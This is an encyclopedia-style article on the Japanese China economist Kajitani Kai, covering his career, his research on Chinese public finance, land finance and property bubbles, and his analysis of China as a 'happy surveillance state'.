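# Kajitani Kai: economist of China at Kobe University and public commentator

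## Training, university posts and approach to studying China

Kajitani Kai (梶谷懐, family name first), born in 1970, is a Japanese economist who studies China's present-day economy. He is a professor at Kobe University's Graduate School of Economics. His research covers how money moves between Beijing and the provinces, and what local governments do to get it. He also writes for people with no training in economics, in paperbacks, magazine reviews and, early on, a blog. He wrote one of the paperbacks, 幸福な監視国家・中国 ("China, the Happy Surveillance State", 2019), with the journalist Takaguchi Kota. It brought him into the debate on digital surveillance. The Japan Forum on International Relations' profile of Takaguchi lists another book they wrote together, *China as It Peaks Out*.

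### Degrees and posts

Kajitani took his master's degree in economics at Kobe University in 1994 and his doctorate there in 2001. Kobe Gakuin University, a private university in the same city, hired him as assistant professor in October 2000 and promoted him to associate professor in April 2004. He stayed until March 2010. These dates come from the short profile printed under his speech in *The 29th Masayoshi Ohira Memorial Prizes*.

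He then returned to Kobe University. NII's *Kajitani Kai*, his entry in the research-grant database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, lists him there as associate professor in 2011 and 2013 and as professor from 2014. Kobe University (2025) lists him as professor in its October 2025 staff table and gives his field as "modern Chinese economy" (現代中国経済論). The Ohira page and an older profile on the website Nippon.com, *Kajitani Kai*, still list him as associate professor.

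### China since 1978

He studies China's economy in the reform era, the period since 1978 in which the country moved from central planning towards markets. Much of the early change came through contracting. A village let a farm household work a piece of land on agreed terms and left the rest to the household, and higher levels of government made similar agreements with lower ones.

Central–local relations, meaning the division of revenue, spending and power between the central government and the provinces, cities and counties, matter a great deal in such a system. Chinese local governments have long collected taxes and supplied local services themselves. Once the reforms began, superiors also judged local officials more by the performance of the local economy, so officials' careers depended partly on raising output. In *書評 梶谷懐著 現代中国の財政金融システム*, a review of Kajitani's 2011 monograph, Okamoto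 Nobuhiro describes the result as a tug-of-war in which the centre wants to control a single national market and each locality wants a hand in running its own economy. In 1994 the central government strengthened its position with the tax-sharing system (分税制), which divided taxes into central, local and shared ones. Local governments still wanted to run their own economies and looked for money elsewhere, increasingly from land.

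### Area studies and the Ohira Prize

The monograph that Okamoto reviewed won Kajitani the Masayoshi Ohira Memorial Prize, a Japanese award named after a former prime minister. In his speech on receiving it, he explained his approach to studying China and defended area studies, which is research that combines several disciplines to understand one country or region as a whole. (Kajitani calls the award the 28th in the speech, but the foundation lists it as the 29th and is more likely to be right.)

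Kajitani said he aimed to understand the reform-era economy as inclusively as he could by following the flow of funds between regions. He used new institutional economics, which studies how rules and incentives shape behaviour, to analyse local governments, and international macroeconomics to analyse exchange rates and global trade imbalances. He admitted that it was "quite precarious" whether these approaches fitted together, but he kept combining them because he thought it wrong to fit China's complex realities to an analysis built on one method. In his account, the job of area studies is to gather the phenomena that a theory leaves out and join them again into a coherent picture.

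The worry about fit had some basis. Okamoto admired the book but could not work out how the overseas factors in it connected with the fiscal and financial system that Beijing and local governments had built between them, a connection that a specialist in either field would not have had to make.

In the second half of the speech, Kajitani complained about universities. International rankings were gaining importance in Japan, and they depend on what academics think of one another's institutions and on papers in influential English-language journals. Most of those journals belong to a single discipline, so a scholar who avoids specialising in one has fewer places to publish work that counts towards the rankings. Kajitani spoke of a strong headwind against area studies. He offered no figures, but his own record fits the description. The books and articles that NII lists for him are overwhelmingly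 in Japanese, and many are chapters in edited volumes. The few exceptions include a co-authored 2020 article in *Prague Economic Papers* and a short 2022 book with Kamo Tomoki, *Political Economy of Reform in China*.

He also had a political reason. Relations between Japan and China were unstable, and he feared that piecemeal knowledge, without the common foundation that area studies could supply, would mislead people about a complicated country.

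His grant records show how far he has put the principle into practice. He led four of the fourteen funded projects listed under his name between 2002 and 2024. In the others he joined teams working on topics including the history of relations between Chinese government and commerce, the structure of one-party rule, labour organisation, and a comparison of development in Russia, China and India.

### Kato Hiroyuki and "vague institutions"

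The longest of these collaborations was at Kobe University, with the economist Kato Hiroyuki (加藤弘之). Kajitani was still at Kobe Gakuin when he joined Kato's project on the development of inland China, which ran from 2002 to 2004. It was followed by a study of rural households that Kato shared with Chen Kuang-hui (2005–2007). Two later projects examined rural urbanisation and the role of local government (2008–2011) and whether China's economic system could last (2013–2015).

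As a graduate student, Harada Tadanao attended Kato's study group at Kobe and travelled with him on surveys in China. In *書評 加藤弘之著 中国経済学入門*, he recalls Kato telling him that a paper is only the tip of an iceberg. Kato said a scholar first has to build up many times its bulk below the waterline, through voracious reading and extensive fieldwork, and then make the tip beautiful too.

Kato's own work led him to the idea of "vague institutions" (曖昧な制度). He started from features of Chinese capitalism that seem to contradict one another. State and private ownership exist side by side, local governments compete like companies, and corruption has accompanied fast growth. Kato thought that many of these features worked because they were vague, whereas the usual view is that they are leftovers China will shed as its markets mature. His last book, as quoted in Tanaka Hitoshi's *加藤弘之著『中国経済学入門』* (2018),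 defines vague institutions as rules, expectations, norms and organisations peculiar to China that cope with high uncertainty by spreading risk and giving individuals as much freedom of action and chance of gain as possible.

Farmland in rural China, for example, belongs to the village collective rather than to the state or private owners, and households hold contracts to cultivate it. Textbook economics would predict waste, since nobody fully owns the land. Kato found successful cases in which villages kept collective ownership, pooled the households' cultivation rights and used the land efficiently, while avoiding the problems that privatisation might have brought. He saw the arrangement as based on an old Chinese practice called *bao* (包), or contracting, an idea he took from the earlier scholar Kashiwa Sukekata. Kajitani (2017), in *地域を越えて広がる「もう一つの資本主義経済」*, explains *bao* as a bargain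 in which one party guarantees the result the other has specified and is free to choose how to achieve it.

Another specialist, Nakagane Katsuji, held that China taken as a whole is a normal country. Kato replied that he did not see it as a special case outside ordinary economics either. He thought its economic system was distinctive, but that comparing institutions across countries could explain the distinctive parts. He saw such comparison as the way to stop treating China as an exception.

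Harada raises two objections that seem to me hard to answer on Kato's own terms. The first is that Kato never settled whether vague institutions are temporary or lasting. He wrote that China must keep and improve them "for the time being", which is a weak basis for the new kind of economics he hoped to found on them. The second is that Kato may have reversed cause and effect. He believed that the confusion of the early reforms had revived *bao*, but Harada suspects that *bao* was there all along and makes the institutions around it vague.

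Kato died in the summer of 2016, a few months after the book came out. That year he and Kajitani also published an edited volume that tested the idea empirically, 二重の罠を超えて進む中国型資本主義 ("Chinese-Style Capitalism Advancing Beyond the Double Trap"). Kajitani reviewed Kato's last book warmly the following January, but he raised a difficulty by comparing it with a study by the anthropologist Ogawa Sayaka of small traders in Tanzania, many of whom do business with southern China. Both authors treat informal business as a type of capitalism in its own right. For Ogawa, however, the state tries to impose formal rules, whereas Kato counted local governments and state-owned firms among the most active users of vagueness. Kato had praised the system's resilience, but Kajitani wondered whether informal business and the state's formal rules might need each other. If small operators make their own flexible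 rules by outwitting rigid official ones, their "other capitalism" may depend on an authoritarian state.

### From blog to paperback

Kajitani was writing for the public well before the prize. Okamoto describes him as one of the first China scholars of his generation in Japan to use a blog and social media, and says that Kajitani's example led him to start publishing online himself. This network helped the monograph get early attention when it appeared in August 2011. Two academics had reviewed it on their blogs by mid-September, six weeks before the newspaper *Nihon Keizai Shimbun* reviewed it.

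But a second book came out in October and, as Okamoto tells it, pushed the monograph into the shade. This was a collection of essays for general readers, 「壁と卵」の現代中国論 ("Contemporary China as 'Wall and Egg'"). The wall and the egg recall a speech that the novelist Murakami Haruki gave in Jerusalem in 2009, in which he used them as images for the system and for the individual who breaks against it. The subtitle asks how to deal with a superpower that is turning into a "risk society", the sociologist Ulrich Beck's term for a society preoccupied with dangers of its own making. (The English version on Nippon.com has this backwards, with a risk-oriented society facing the mighty nation.)

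He developed the theme of risk in a paper written in Chinese after the anti-Japanese protests of autumn 2012, when crowds attacked Japanese companies and shops. In *中国经济中存在的风险与不确定性* ("Risk and Uncertainty in the Chinese Economy") he borrows the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. An insurer can calculate the odds of a traffic accident and price that risk, but under true uncertainty nobody knows what may happen. Kajitani thought economic relations between Japan and China had come close to that condition. His cases were shadow banking, local government debt and the state's interventions in the economy. He concluded, much as in the Ohira speech, that someone who does not understand how the Chinese system is built cannot tell how large its risks are.

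Two more books discuss China alongside Japan. The 2015 book is about 「脱近代」の誘惑, "the temptation to leave modernity behind", and, according to its subtitle, rethinks what people call "Asian". The word "temptation" suggests that Kajitani distrusts the idea of an Asian way out of the modern world. He also distrusts the opposite story, at least in his later academic work. *中国経済における「制度」の連続性をめぐって*, his 2021 chapter on how far China's present institutions continue its traditional ones, criticises economists who divide the world in two by tying markets under the rule of law to Western individualism and attributing everyone else's commercial customs to authoritarian government or closed communities.

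日本と中国経済 ("Japan and the Chinese Economy"), a mass-market paperback published in 2016, covers what its subtitle calls a hundred years of exchange and conflict. It places the quarrels of the 2010s in the longer history of dealings between the two countries, the sort of background Kajitani had told the Ohira audience was missing.

Around the same time, he was reviewing books for *Gaiko*, a Japanese magazine on diplomacy. His reviews tend to start from something Japanese readers have half noticed. *「法」をめぐる日中の認識のギャップはどこから来るのか* (2018), on why Japanese and Chinese people see law differently, opens with the murder of a Chinese student in Tokyo by another Chinese national. The case was seen as an ordinary crime in Japan, while in China the victim's mother took it to social media. In *中国は「農業調整問題」を克服できるか* (2018), on Chinese farming, he complains that Japanese reporting focuses on property bubbles and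 Shenzhen start-ups in the cities, leaving readers to picture villages as poor places that growth has passed by. He contrasts that picture with his own recent visits to villages in Sichuan and Zhejiang.

In 2023 he also supervised the Japanese translation of a collection by the Chinese economist Zhou Qiren. Watanabe Mariko (2025), in *現実世界と対話する経済学*, reviews the collection as a record of how Zhou's views on property rights developed during China's reforms.

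## Public finance, land and growth: the research and the two main books

Kajitani's two main books on the Chinese economy are the monograph that won him the Ohira prize, 現代中国の財政金融システム ("The Fiscal and Financial System of Contemporary China", 2011), and a paperback for general readers, 中国経済講義 ("Lectures on the Chinese Economy", 2018). The monograph covers the period from the start of the reform era to the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis. Its first five chapters examine the contest over money between Beijing and the provinces, and the last three examine how local governments raised their own money.

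### Local autonomy and inflation in the 1980s

Under central planning the state budget and the banks formed a single system in which the banks did very little. In the 1980s Beijing let local governments keep and spend more of the revenue they collected. Local economies boomed, the central budget became less important, and bank loans replaced some budget spending. Ohashi Hideo (2012), reviewing the monograph in the journal *Ajia Keizai*, attributes the period's inflation to this expansion of lending.

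Kajitani treats local governments as rent seekers, rent being income above what a competitive market would pay. Officials could get it because they had influence over credit and markets were new. He counts local governments' extra-budgetary funds, which they raised and spent outside the official budget, as their share of this rent. Much of this money came from company profits. The economic historian Kajima Jun, in his review of the monograph, reports that Kajitani found a sharp difference between township and village enterprises and state-owned firms under local control. Township and village enterprises had to compete with firms from other regions, which kept them fairly efficient. The state-owned firms bargained with Beijing to keep their profits and borrowed from local state banks, so losses did not force them to change. New loans covered the losses, and the extra money pushed up prices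 across the economy.

Cash also moved between regions. The central bank supplied large amounts of currency to inland banks that were short of funds, and much of it ended up in the richer coastal provinces. Low productivity raised costs and therefore prices inland, while the problem on the coast was too much demand. The flow of cash to the coast made the economy hard to manage from Beijing.

### Recentralisation and the foreign reserves

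Inflation gave the central government a reason to take back control. The government introduced the tax-sharing system in 1994 and turned the People's Bank of China into a conventional central bank. The financial reforms also made it harder for local officials to pressure bank branches.

The People's Bank had created most of China's base money, the cash and bank reserves on which banks build their lending, by lending to banks. From the 1990s it did so mainly by buying foreign assets. When a country holds its exchange rate down and dollars flow in, its central bank buys the dollars with new money. China's money supply therefore came to depend on trade and foreign capital as well as on bargains with the provinces.

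Kajitani uses a proposal by the economists Olivier Blanchard and Francesco Giavazzi to test what this meant for policy. They wanted China to spend more on social services, so that people would save less and regional gaps would narrow, and to free the exchange rate to deal with overheating. They assumed that China had a national financial market, but the market was split along regional lines. Zhu Rongji, who ran economic policy in the 1990s, had already tried something similar. His government loosened credit and raised spending after the Asian financial crisis of 1997, but much of the spending went into local industrial projects that did not necessarily help poorer regions.

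This is one of the two chapters that prompted Okamoto's complaint about the overseas factors. Domestic divisions affect the currency because a split financial market weakens any national policy, including exchange-rate policy. The reverse influence is clearer in Kajitani's work on land, where money from abroad feeds property booms that local governments profit from.

Ohashi wants more on how the institutions developed. Kajitani writes that fiscal and monetary policy worked together in a bold expansion in 2008 and 2009. Ohashi points out that this was possible only because the state had been building a fiscal and financial system since a Communist Party decision of 1993. He would have liked the book to ask which institutions make which policies possible and why, for example, years of talk about developing a bond market in China had produced little. He concedes that the book did not set out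 to do this. He rates the book's empirical work well above that of the "database and Excel economists" who had multiplied as Chinese data became easier to download.

### Who bears the loss when a province has a bad year

Economists use the term risk sharing for whatever keeps people's spending from falling as much as their province's output. If output falls by 10% and spending by only 4%, for example, risk sharing has absorbed 60% of the shock, and it would have absorbed all of it if spending had not fallen. This can happen through the state budget, when the province pays less tax or gets more subsidy, or through savings, loans or income from assets held elsewhere.

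Kajitani used fiscal and financial data from the 1980s on to estimate these effects for Chinese provinces. The cushioning through the budget and savings dropped sharply after 1994. Regular redistribution between provinces, as distinct from help in a bad year, also dropped sharply. Investment in the 1990s showed a stronger "home bias", meaning that savings tended to stay in their own province.

Kajitani concludes that the reforms of the 1990s reduced the flow of money between regions and so widened the gaps between them. This is the book's most surprising finding, because the 1994 reform was supposed to strengthen the central government. Ohashi partly attributes the wider gaps to tax rebates that Beijing kept to protect what each province had received before the reform, an arrangement that worked badly for inland provinces. Kajitani blames the fiscal and financial reforms together, since a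 before-and-after comparison can hardly separate the effects of reforms that happened at the same time.

He then looked at what Beijing's subsidies to the interior paid for. He ran regressions on county data for 1997 to 2003, mostly from western China, to explain how much each county received. Income per head, the share of ethnic minorities and whether a county counted as poor, lay on a border or belonged to a Tibetan autonomous area all mattered. But population and area stood out, because they determine how many serving and retired officials a county has to support. The subsidies largely covered shortfalls in day-to-day budgets, and a county that wanted to develop had to find the money itself.

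Okamoto models the contest as a game. The centre either tightens or loosens its control, and a local government either yields or acts independently. In each cell below, the local government's payoff comes first, and x > y > 0.

| | Centre tightens | Centre loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **Local government yields** | y, x | 0, 0 |
| **Local government goes its own way** | a, b | x, y |

If a and b are zero, the country settles into either a centralised or a decentralised system, depending on its history. But if a is larger than y, a local government does better going its own way whatever Beijing does, and if b is also larger than y, Beijing does better tightening control. Local governments then permanently go their own way while Beijing permanently tightens. The difference between a and y is the local government's rent, so the outcome depends on whether local officials can find a source of rent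 that Beijing does not control. That source was the banks in the 1980s and land after 1994.

### Land finance

The state owns China's urban land, so local governments sell the right to use a plot for a fixed term: 70 years for housing, 50 for industry and 40 for shops. Shenzhen made the first such sale in 1987, following the example of colonial Hong Kong. Kajitani (2016), in *Land Markets and Regional Government Rent Seeking Behavior*, an English version of the monograph's seventh chapter, traces how the proceeds were split. The central government at first took 40%, then 32%, and from 1992 only 5%. Local governments have kept all the proceeds since 1994, under the same reform that reduced their control over tax revenue.

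A 1998 revision of the land law required the state to expropriate farmland from the village collectives before anyone could build on it. The local government paid farmers six to ten times the value of an average year's harvest in compensation, sold the plot for much more, and kept the difference. Beijing had tightened the rules partly to protect farmland, but making the local government the only seller created a shortage that pushed prices up. Beijing then tried to cool the market by restricting property loans and raising down payments. Kajitani finds that these measures worked only for a while, which he attributes to the local governments' stake in the market.

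Local governments also charge very different prices for land depending on its use. A factory owner can choose another city, whereas people who need a flat near their work cannot easily do so. In September 2015 the average price was 757 yuan per square metre for industrial land, 5,421 for residential land and 6,701 for commercial land. Buyers cannot profit by building flats on factory land, because the local government controls the use of each plot.

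Kajima thinks Kajitani's history skips the nearly thirty years of planning before the reform era. The monograph opens with the late empire and the Republic (1912–49), and Kajitani sees the reform era as similar, with local powers raising their own funds and markets divided. But public ownership of all land dates from the socialist transformation of 1956, and it let local governments after 1978 seek rent from land far more widely, and more legally, than their predecessors could. Kajima concedes that a historian's complaint may be slightly beside the point in a book about the present, but it bears directly on land finance, which could not work without public ownership of land.

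Kajitani's next project asked whether local governments undercut one another on factory land. Kajitani and Fujii (2016), in *Spatial analysis of competition among local governments and the price of land*, studied Zhejiang, a coastal province. Chinese local governments cannot set their own tax rates, so they cannot attract firms by cutting taxes, but cheap land comes to much the same thing as a subsidy. In the model, capital moves between two regions until it earns the same in both:

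f′(k₁) + t₁ = f′(k₂) + t₂

Here k is capital per person, f′(k) is what a little more capital would yield, and t is the subsidy. This yield falls as capital accumulates, so if region 2 raises its subsidy, capital leaves region 1 until what remains there yields enough to make up the difference. Region 1 responds by raising its subsidy if its people value public services highly, and by lowering it if they do not.

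Nobody publishes the subsidies, so Kajitani and Fujii looked for their effect on prices. If counties compete, the price of industrial land in one should depend on the price in neighbouring counties. They combined county statistics with the auction records that local governments post online and ran a spatial lag model, a regression that uses neighbours' prices to help explain a county's own. According to the project's official summary in the KAKEN database, surrounding land prices had a significant effect on the local price of industrial land. This fits the idea of competition but does not quite prove it, since neighbouring counties also share roads, ports and workers, so their prices would move together to some extent anyway. Kajitani returned to the Zhejiang case with Kamo Tomoki in *Land Market Competition Among Local Governments* (2022), a chapter of their short English book.

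Until 2001 local governments sold most land by private negotiation, and critics complained that the prices and procedures were opaque. Beijing then pushed for open auctions. Kajitani studied corruption in these auctions in seven large cities. He presented the study in St Petersburg in 2017 and published it in Kobe University's economics journal in 2018, according to NII's list of his publications.

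### 中国経済講義 and the quarrel over statistics

The 2018 paperback has the subtitle "from the reliability of statistics to the future of growth". Starting with statistics made sense in Japan, where most popular books on China treat its GDP figures as lies, as Taniguchi (2017) complains in *中国のGDP統計に対する批判は適切か*. He examined the usual criticisms and found them all misplaced, though he did not conclude that the figures were fully reliable. Kato and Mitsunami (2016), in *中国のGDP統計の信頼性について*, report that some people online insisted the economy had really shrunk in 2015, when the official growth rate was 6.9%, while moderates thought the official figure could be trusted up to a point.

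Kajitani published an article on the reliability of China's official GDP in 2003, and in 2016 he wrote a piece on whether Chinese statistics were really nonsense. The reading list he posted on his blog for the 2016 piece includes both a Chinese article declaring the country's statistics true and credible and a Japanese estimate that growth, officially 7%, might be nearer 5%.

His use of official figures suggests that he considers them imperfect but usable. In a December 2024 essay for the monthly *Sekai*, *中国経済は日本化するのか* ("Is China's Economy Turning Japanese?"), he quotes official growth figures for the first quarter of that year: 5.3% for GDP, 6.1% for industrial output and 4.7% for retail sales. He is less interested in whether the GDP figure is exactly right than in the gap between industrial output and retail sales, which shows that factories are producing more than Chinese households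 will buy. He cites the business magazine *Caixin* on idle capacity in particular industries.

### The rational bubble

In the monograph's last empirical chapter, Kajitani claimed that China's property bubble was to some degree rational, an idea he would return to for more than a decade. In a rational bubble, buyers pay more than an asset's fundamental value because they expect to resell it at a higher price.

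Kajitani explains how a property bubble can last in *ピークアウトする中国経済* ("China's Economy Peaks Out"), his slides for a talk at a Japanese Ministry of Finance research institute in February 2025. In an economy that grows by 20% from one generation to the next, where savings earn 10%, a young worker who earns 1 million yen and saves half has 550,000 yen to live on in old age. If she puts the 500,000 yen into a flat instead, the next generation, which earns 1.2 million and also saves half, can pay her 600,000 for it. She is 50,000 yen better off, even if the flat has become no more useful, and her buyers can expect the same when they sell. A government bond paying 20% would give the same result, because in both cases the old live on the savings of a younger generation that has more to save.

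The arrangement depends on growth staying above the interest rate. For example, a bubble might start at half a year's national output and grow at an interest rate of 3%. If the economy grows at 6%, the bubble is worth about 28% of a year's output after twenty years, and people can keep buying it with a shrinking share of their income. If the economy grows at 2%, the bubble reaches about 61% after twenty years and passes a full year's output after about seventy-one. Eventually the young cannot afford it, and buyers who expect this will stop buying earlier.

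Economists call the favourable case dynamic inefficiency, meaning that a country has invested so much that extra capital earns less than the rate of growth. Kajitani looked for it in China using a test by the economist Andrew Abel and his colleagues, which compares the share of output going into investment with the share going to owners of capital. If the investment share is larger, capital absorbs more than it gives back. Many regions met this condition, especially in the west, and most clearly in 2003, 2006 and 2007. On this reading, the bubble gave savers a better place to put their money than more factories and helped to sustain fast growth. But the test strictly requires the imbalance to last, and a few years of heavy investment are weak evidence of that.

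Kajitani also connected the investment drive led by local governments with China's trade surplus and the world's financial imbalances. Okamoto was unconvinced and thought strong exports and domestic causes could explain the bubble without global imbalances. Okamoto's view has some support, because a country's external surplus equals its saving minus its investment. An investment boom by itself makes the surplus smaller, so Kajitani's argument holds only if saving rose more than investment.

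### Peaking out

He applied the idea to the property slump in a 2023 talk and then in his 2025 book with Takaguchi, ピークアウトする中国. Its subtitle refers to the limits of the "rational bubble" and of what Kajitani calls 殺到する経済, an economy in which firms rush all at once into whatever is booming.

The slump began with a change of policy in August 2020, when the government set "three red lines" for developers. These limited their debts relative to their assets and equity and required them to hold enough cash to cover short-term borrowing. Evergrande, one of the largest developers, partly defaulted in December 2021. By the summer of 2022 buyers of unfinished flats were refusing to pay their mortgages. Prices recovered briefly in early 2023 and then fell again. *Gaiko* (2025) reported late that year that home building and sales had fallen to less than half their former level and that big-city prices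 were at least 30% below their peak. The boom ended after officials cut off credit, which is awkward for a pure theory of rational bubbles, because such a theory can explain why a bubble may last but not when it will end.

The theory is more useful in explaining why the slump hurt so much. Public pensions in China are small, and families had relied on flats whose value kept rising. Better-off parents often bought a second flat for a son to live in when he married, hoping that the couple would support them later. Kajitani cites research by Wei Shang-Jin and colleagues which found that house prices rose faster in places with more men relative to women, where competition for brides was fiercer. When prices fell, people of all ages lost part of what they had counted on for old age, and they spent less.

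Here he disagrees with Richard Koo, an economist at Nomura Research Institute whose account of Japan's stagnation found a large audience in China. Koo thinks that companies whose assets have lost value pay down debt instead of investing, and that the state must borrow in their place. Kajitani agrees that the state should spend, but he thinks the main damage in China was to household consumption. Chinese companies were investing heavily, which caused the second problem in the book's subtitle.

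From 2021, new bank lending moved quickly out of property and into industry and green technology. Kajitani sees the property slump and the glut of green goods as two aspects of the same problem. Chinese car makers used 62% of their capacity in 2017 and 48% in 2023, and the country's solar-panel factories could supply two and a half times world demand. He does not think subsidies alone explain the glut. In the 2000s, many small firms in and around Shenzhen rushed into making cheap copycat mobile phones with hardly any government help, and prices collapsed in the same way. Older industries with too much capacity, such as steel, consisted largely of state-owned firms that Beijing could order to cut back. Firms in the new industries are mostly private and harder to restrain. Kajitani allows that demand from developing countries may still absorb some of the surplus.

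His remedy is more public spending and better social security, so that people do not have to rely on rising flat prices for their old age. In the slides he jokingly calls this, with a question mark, actively promoting "Japanisation". The idea has a basis in the work of the economist Sakurakawa Masaya, who argues that when growth exceeds interest rates, bubbles move from one asset to another. In Japan, after property and shares collapsed, the bubble moved into government bonds, which have financed the country's huge deficits. China's central government could in principle make the same shift. In November 2024 it announced that 10 trillion yuan of local bonds would replace debts that local governments had kept off their books. Kajitani noted that swapping one debt for another does not directly stimulate the economy.

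## From economic institutions to the "happy surveillance state"

In 2016 Kajitani was publishing mainly on land prices, wages and China's currency. That October he gave a talk to the Japan Association for Modern China Studies on "spontaneous order" in Chinese society, meaning order that nobody designs but that grows out of people's dealings. Its journal published his article of the same title in 2017. NII also lists a 2017 conference talk in Kyoto on whether Chinese innovation could last, given the country's institutions, and a 2018 book chapter on spontaneous order under "decentralised authoritarianism". In October 2018 he spoke to the Society for the History of Social Thought about civil society in East Asia and rule by "architecture".

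The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig uses "architecture" for the way a designed environment steers people without giving them orders. A ticket gate, for example, stops a passenger who has no ticket, whatever she thinks of the fare rules. *21世紀の監視社会論* (Tabata 2026), a survey of writing on the surveillance society, describes a related idea that the critic Azuma Hiroki put forward in 2002 and 2003. Azuma described a form of power that changes people's surroundings and leaves their minds alone. He contrasted it with the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching and so learn to discipline themselves. Controlling people through their surroundings is close to the opposite of spontaneous order, because a designer decides in advance what people will be able to do. It also leaves little room for the leeway that Kato admired in "vague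 institutions".

*"Surveillance Socialization" of China and the Role of Civil Society* (Kajitani, 2019) describes a society in which the government or big companies control behaviour through the personal information they have gathered and the "social architecture" built on it. Kajitani and Takaguchi Kota published the paperback 幸福な監視国家・中国 the same year. Takaguchi, born in 1976, writes on Chinese companies and the Chinese community in Japan, according to the Japan Forum on International Relations. He later wrote his own book on whether digital surveillance could control 1.4 billion people.

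### Convenience in exchange for data

Kajitani restates the book's thesis in a 2021 article on the pandemic, *コロナ禍への監視国家中国と国民の対応* ("Surveillance-State China and Its People's Response to the Pandemic"). China's rulers use big data to give citizens convenience and economic benefits, and use the same data to keep society stable and improve public safety. He and Takaguchi call this a "happy surveillance state".

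The description "happy surveillance state" holds only if people gain something from the system, the authorities can use the records it creates against crime and unrest, and many citizens accept the exchange. A payment app, for example, saves a shopper time and brings a small trader customers, while keeping a record of both. Citizens' acceptance is harder to establish, and without it the word "happy" has no basis. If they do accept it, the system is both utilitarian and paternalistic. It is utilitarian because the government would judge it a success by the total well-being it produces, and paternalistic because the government interferes with people's choices for their own supposed good, without asking each person first.

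Kajitani has offered mostly impressions as evidence of acceptance. In a 2020 dialogue with the political theorist Uno Shigeki, *コロナ禍で問い直される「国家」と「個人」* ("The State and the Individual, Reconsidered in the Pandemic"), he reported that people working in China, including Japanese, all said they felt much safer there than they would in Japan. He also thought that most Chinese, even liberals critical of Xi Jinping, preferred their government's handling of the virus to America's. He cited no survey of Chinese opinion, but he did cite a March 2020 Gallup International poll of thirty countries, which asked whether people would sacrifice some of their human rights to help stop the virus. On average 75% said they would, with 93% in Italy and 32% in Japan, the lowest share of any country polled. Kajitani doubted that this reflected a strong attachment to rights in Japan. He suspected that Europeans had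 pictured limits on movement, while Japanese respondents had pictured Chinese-style censorship and recoiled.

Still, the poll fits another of the book's claims, that the problem is not peculiar to China. Kajitani told Uno that he and Takaguchi had not wanted to portray Chinese surveillance as a Cold War terror out of George Orwell's *1984*. They treated it as part of a tightening of control through technology also under way in Japan and the West. Tabata gives the Japanese example of the data scientist Miyata Hiroaki, who proposed a society that would use data to suit each person as well as possible and thought the pandemic was the moment to move towards it. Miyata adapted the utilitarian slogan to "the greatest happiness of the greatest *diversity*".

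### Citizens and algorithms

The book calls for citizens to control the technology. Kajitani explained the idea to Uno with a diagram from the book. One side shows what he calls civic publicness (市民的公共性), in which citizens deal with the government through parliaments, NGOs and general laws. The other shows algorithmic publicness, in which systems collect data on people's behaviour, thoughts and wants, sort people into segments and return services tailored to each. The designers tune these systems to a goal, such as safer streets or higher incomes, and people gradually adopt the "desirable" behaviour without noticing. In this first diagram, public opinion and laws such as the European Union's data-protection regulation constrain the algorithms. In a second diagram, the algorithmic side has grown. Parliament and the law still supply formal legitimacy, but in practice the algorithms function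 as the law.

To stay in the first diagram, citizens would have to discuss which decisions to leave to AI and which information to give to the state or to big technology companies. Kajitani admitted that he was not very optimistic. Supporters of democratic limits seemed to him always on the defensive, and they had no ready answer when asked how much infection risk a person's privacy was worth.

Uno summed up Kajitani's earlier work as showing that China has traditionally had weaker bodies between the individual and the state than Europe and America, so that technology now connects the two directly. Kajitani saw some hope in China's habit of trying things locally and spreading what works, as Shenzhen's small firms do. But he thought the whole country became uniform whenever the issue was disease control, Hong Kong or territory. Five or six years earlier, he said, foreign researchers could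 still do fieldwork in villages fairly freely. By 2020 the authorities had held some people for long periods merely for possessing unpublished documents.

Japan's government, by contrast, had no direct access to individuals' data, so it sent cash and cloth masks to households, and both arrived late. Kajitani thought this old-fashioned system limited surveillance, but he did not think it amounted to a strong civil society. During the state of emergency, self-appointed "self-restraint police" had harassed restaurants that stayed open and drivers with number plates from other prefectures.

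The word "happy" fits worst in Xinjiang, where the state has interned large numbers of Uyghurs. The book points out that the camps are inhumane. Geoffrey Cain's book on the region, which Tabata includes in the survey, shows the government watching Uyghurs with AI, facial recognition and cameras while technology companies cooperate for business reasons. The Uyghurs under this surveillance never agreed to any exchange. A well-known weakness of utilitarianism is that total well-being can rise while a minority suffers terribly, for example if millions of people elsewhere feel a little safer. Xinjiang therefore does little to disprove Kajitani's description of Chinese rule as utilitarian, but it is strong evidence against treating that description as praise.

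### The pandemic

In the 2021 article, Kajitani wrote that the pandemic had made the pattern clearer. The government sealed off Wuhan, quickly built isolation hospitals, sent in medical staff from all over the country and used phone data to enforce quarantine. He wrote that such measures, though clearly the best way to prevent infection, would once have met too much resistance even in China.

The health code was the most typical of them. It combined phone location data, collected through apps such as Alipay and WeChat Pay, with public transport records and personal health information to give each person a colour showing their risk of infection. People with a yellow or red code could not enter restaurants and many other places. Those with a clear code could work and shop as usual, so many people thought the system was good for business as well as health. The code is a good example of what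 Kajitani means by architecture, because restaurants turned away people with red codes and nobody had to persuade them to stay away.

The article also describes what happened to people who spoke out. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned on social media in December 2019 that an illness like SARS was spreading. The authorities punished him for spreading rumours, and he died of the disease on 7 February. Two citizen journalists who had shown the world conditions in the city, Chen Qiushi and Fang Bin, disappeared into detention that month. For a while, anger at the local cover-up allowed critics to be heard. Well-known professors and human-rights lawyers published a letter demanding free speech and blaming the epidemic on the denial of people's right to know.

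This criticism faded once the controls began to work, and gave way to talk of a "people's war", Mao's term for a war fought by mobilised peasants and workers. The government used the term for its campaign against the virus, and Wang Hui, a leading thinker of China's New Left, praised the campaign in the same terms in April 2020. In Japan, Hane Jiro followed Wang's reasoning and called the result a victory for science.

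Kajitani answers them with an economic argument. In Mao's usage, "the people" meant a force that would overturn class relations. In 2020 the Chinese government left those relations as they were and let the weakest workers bear the economic shock. Japan and the United States gave their citizens cash and compensated closed businesses on an unprecedented scale. China did very little of this and put its money into "new infrastructure" such as 5G networks, data centres and AI. Official urban unemployment reached 6.2% in February, the highest since publication began. Kajitani cites an estimate by MUFG Bank's China researchers that put the true rate in March at about 20%, or 70 to 80 million people, more than 70% of them rural migrant workers.

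Some companies that were short of staff temporarily took on employees of closed restaurants, hotels and supermarkets. Premier Li Keqiang praised street stalls as a source of jobs. Kajitani argues that Chinese firms can easily lay off and hire low-skilled workers, and that this helped the country through the crisis and hid how bad it was. His own evidence therefore complicates the picture of a contented public, because a professional with a clear health code and a migrant who had lost her job had very different reasons to be happy with the same surveillance state.

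### Looking for a way past utilitarianism

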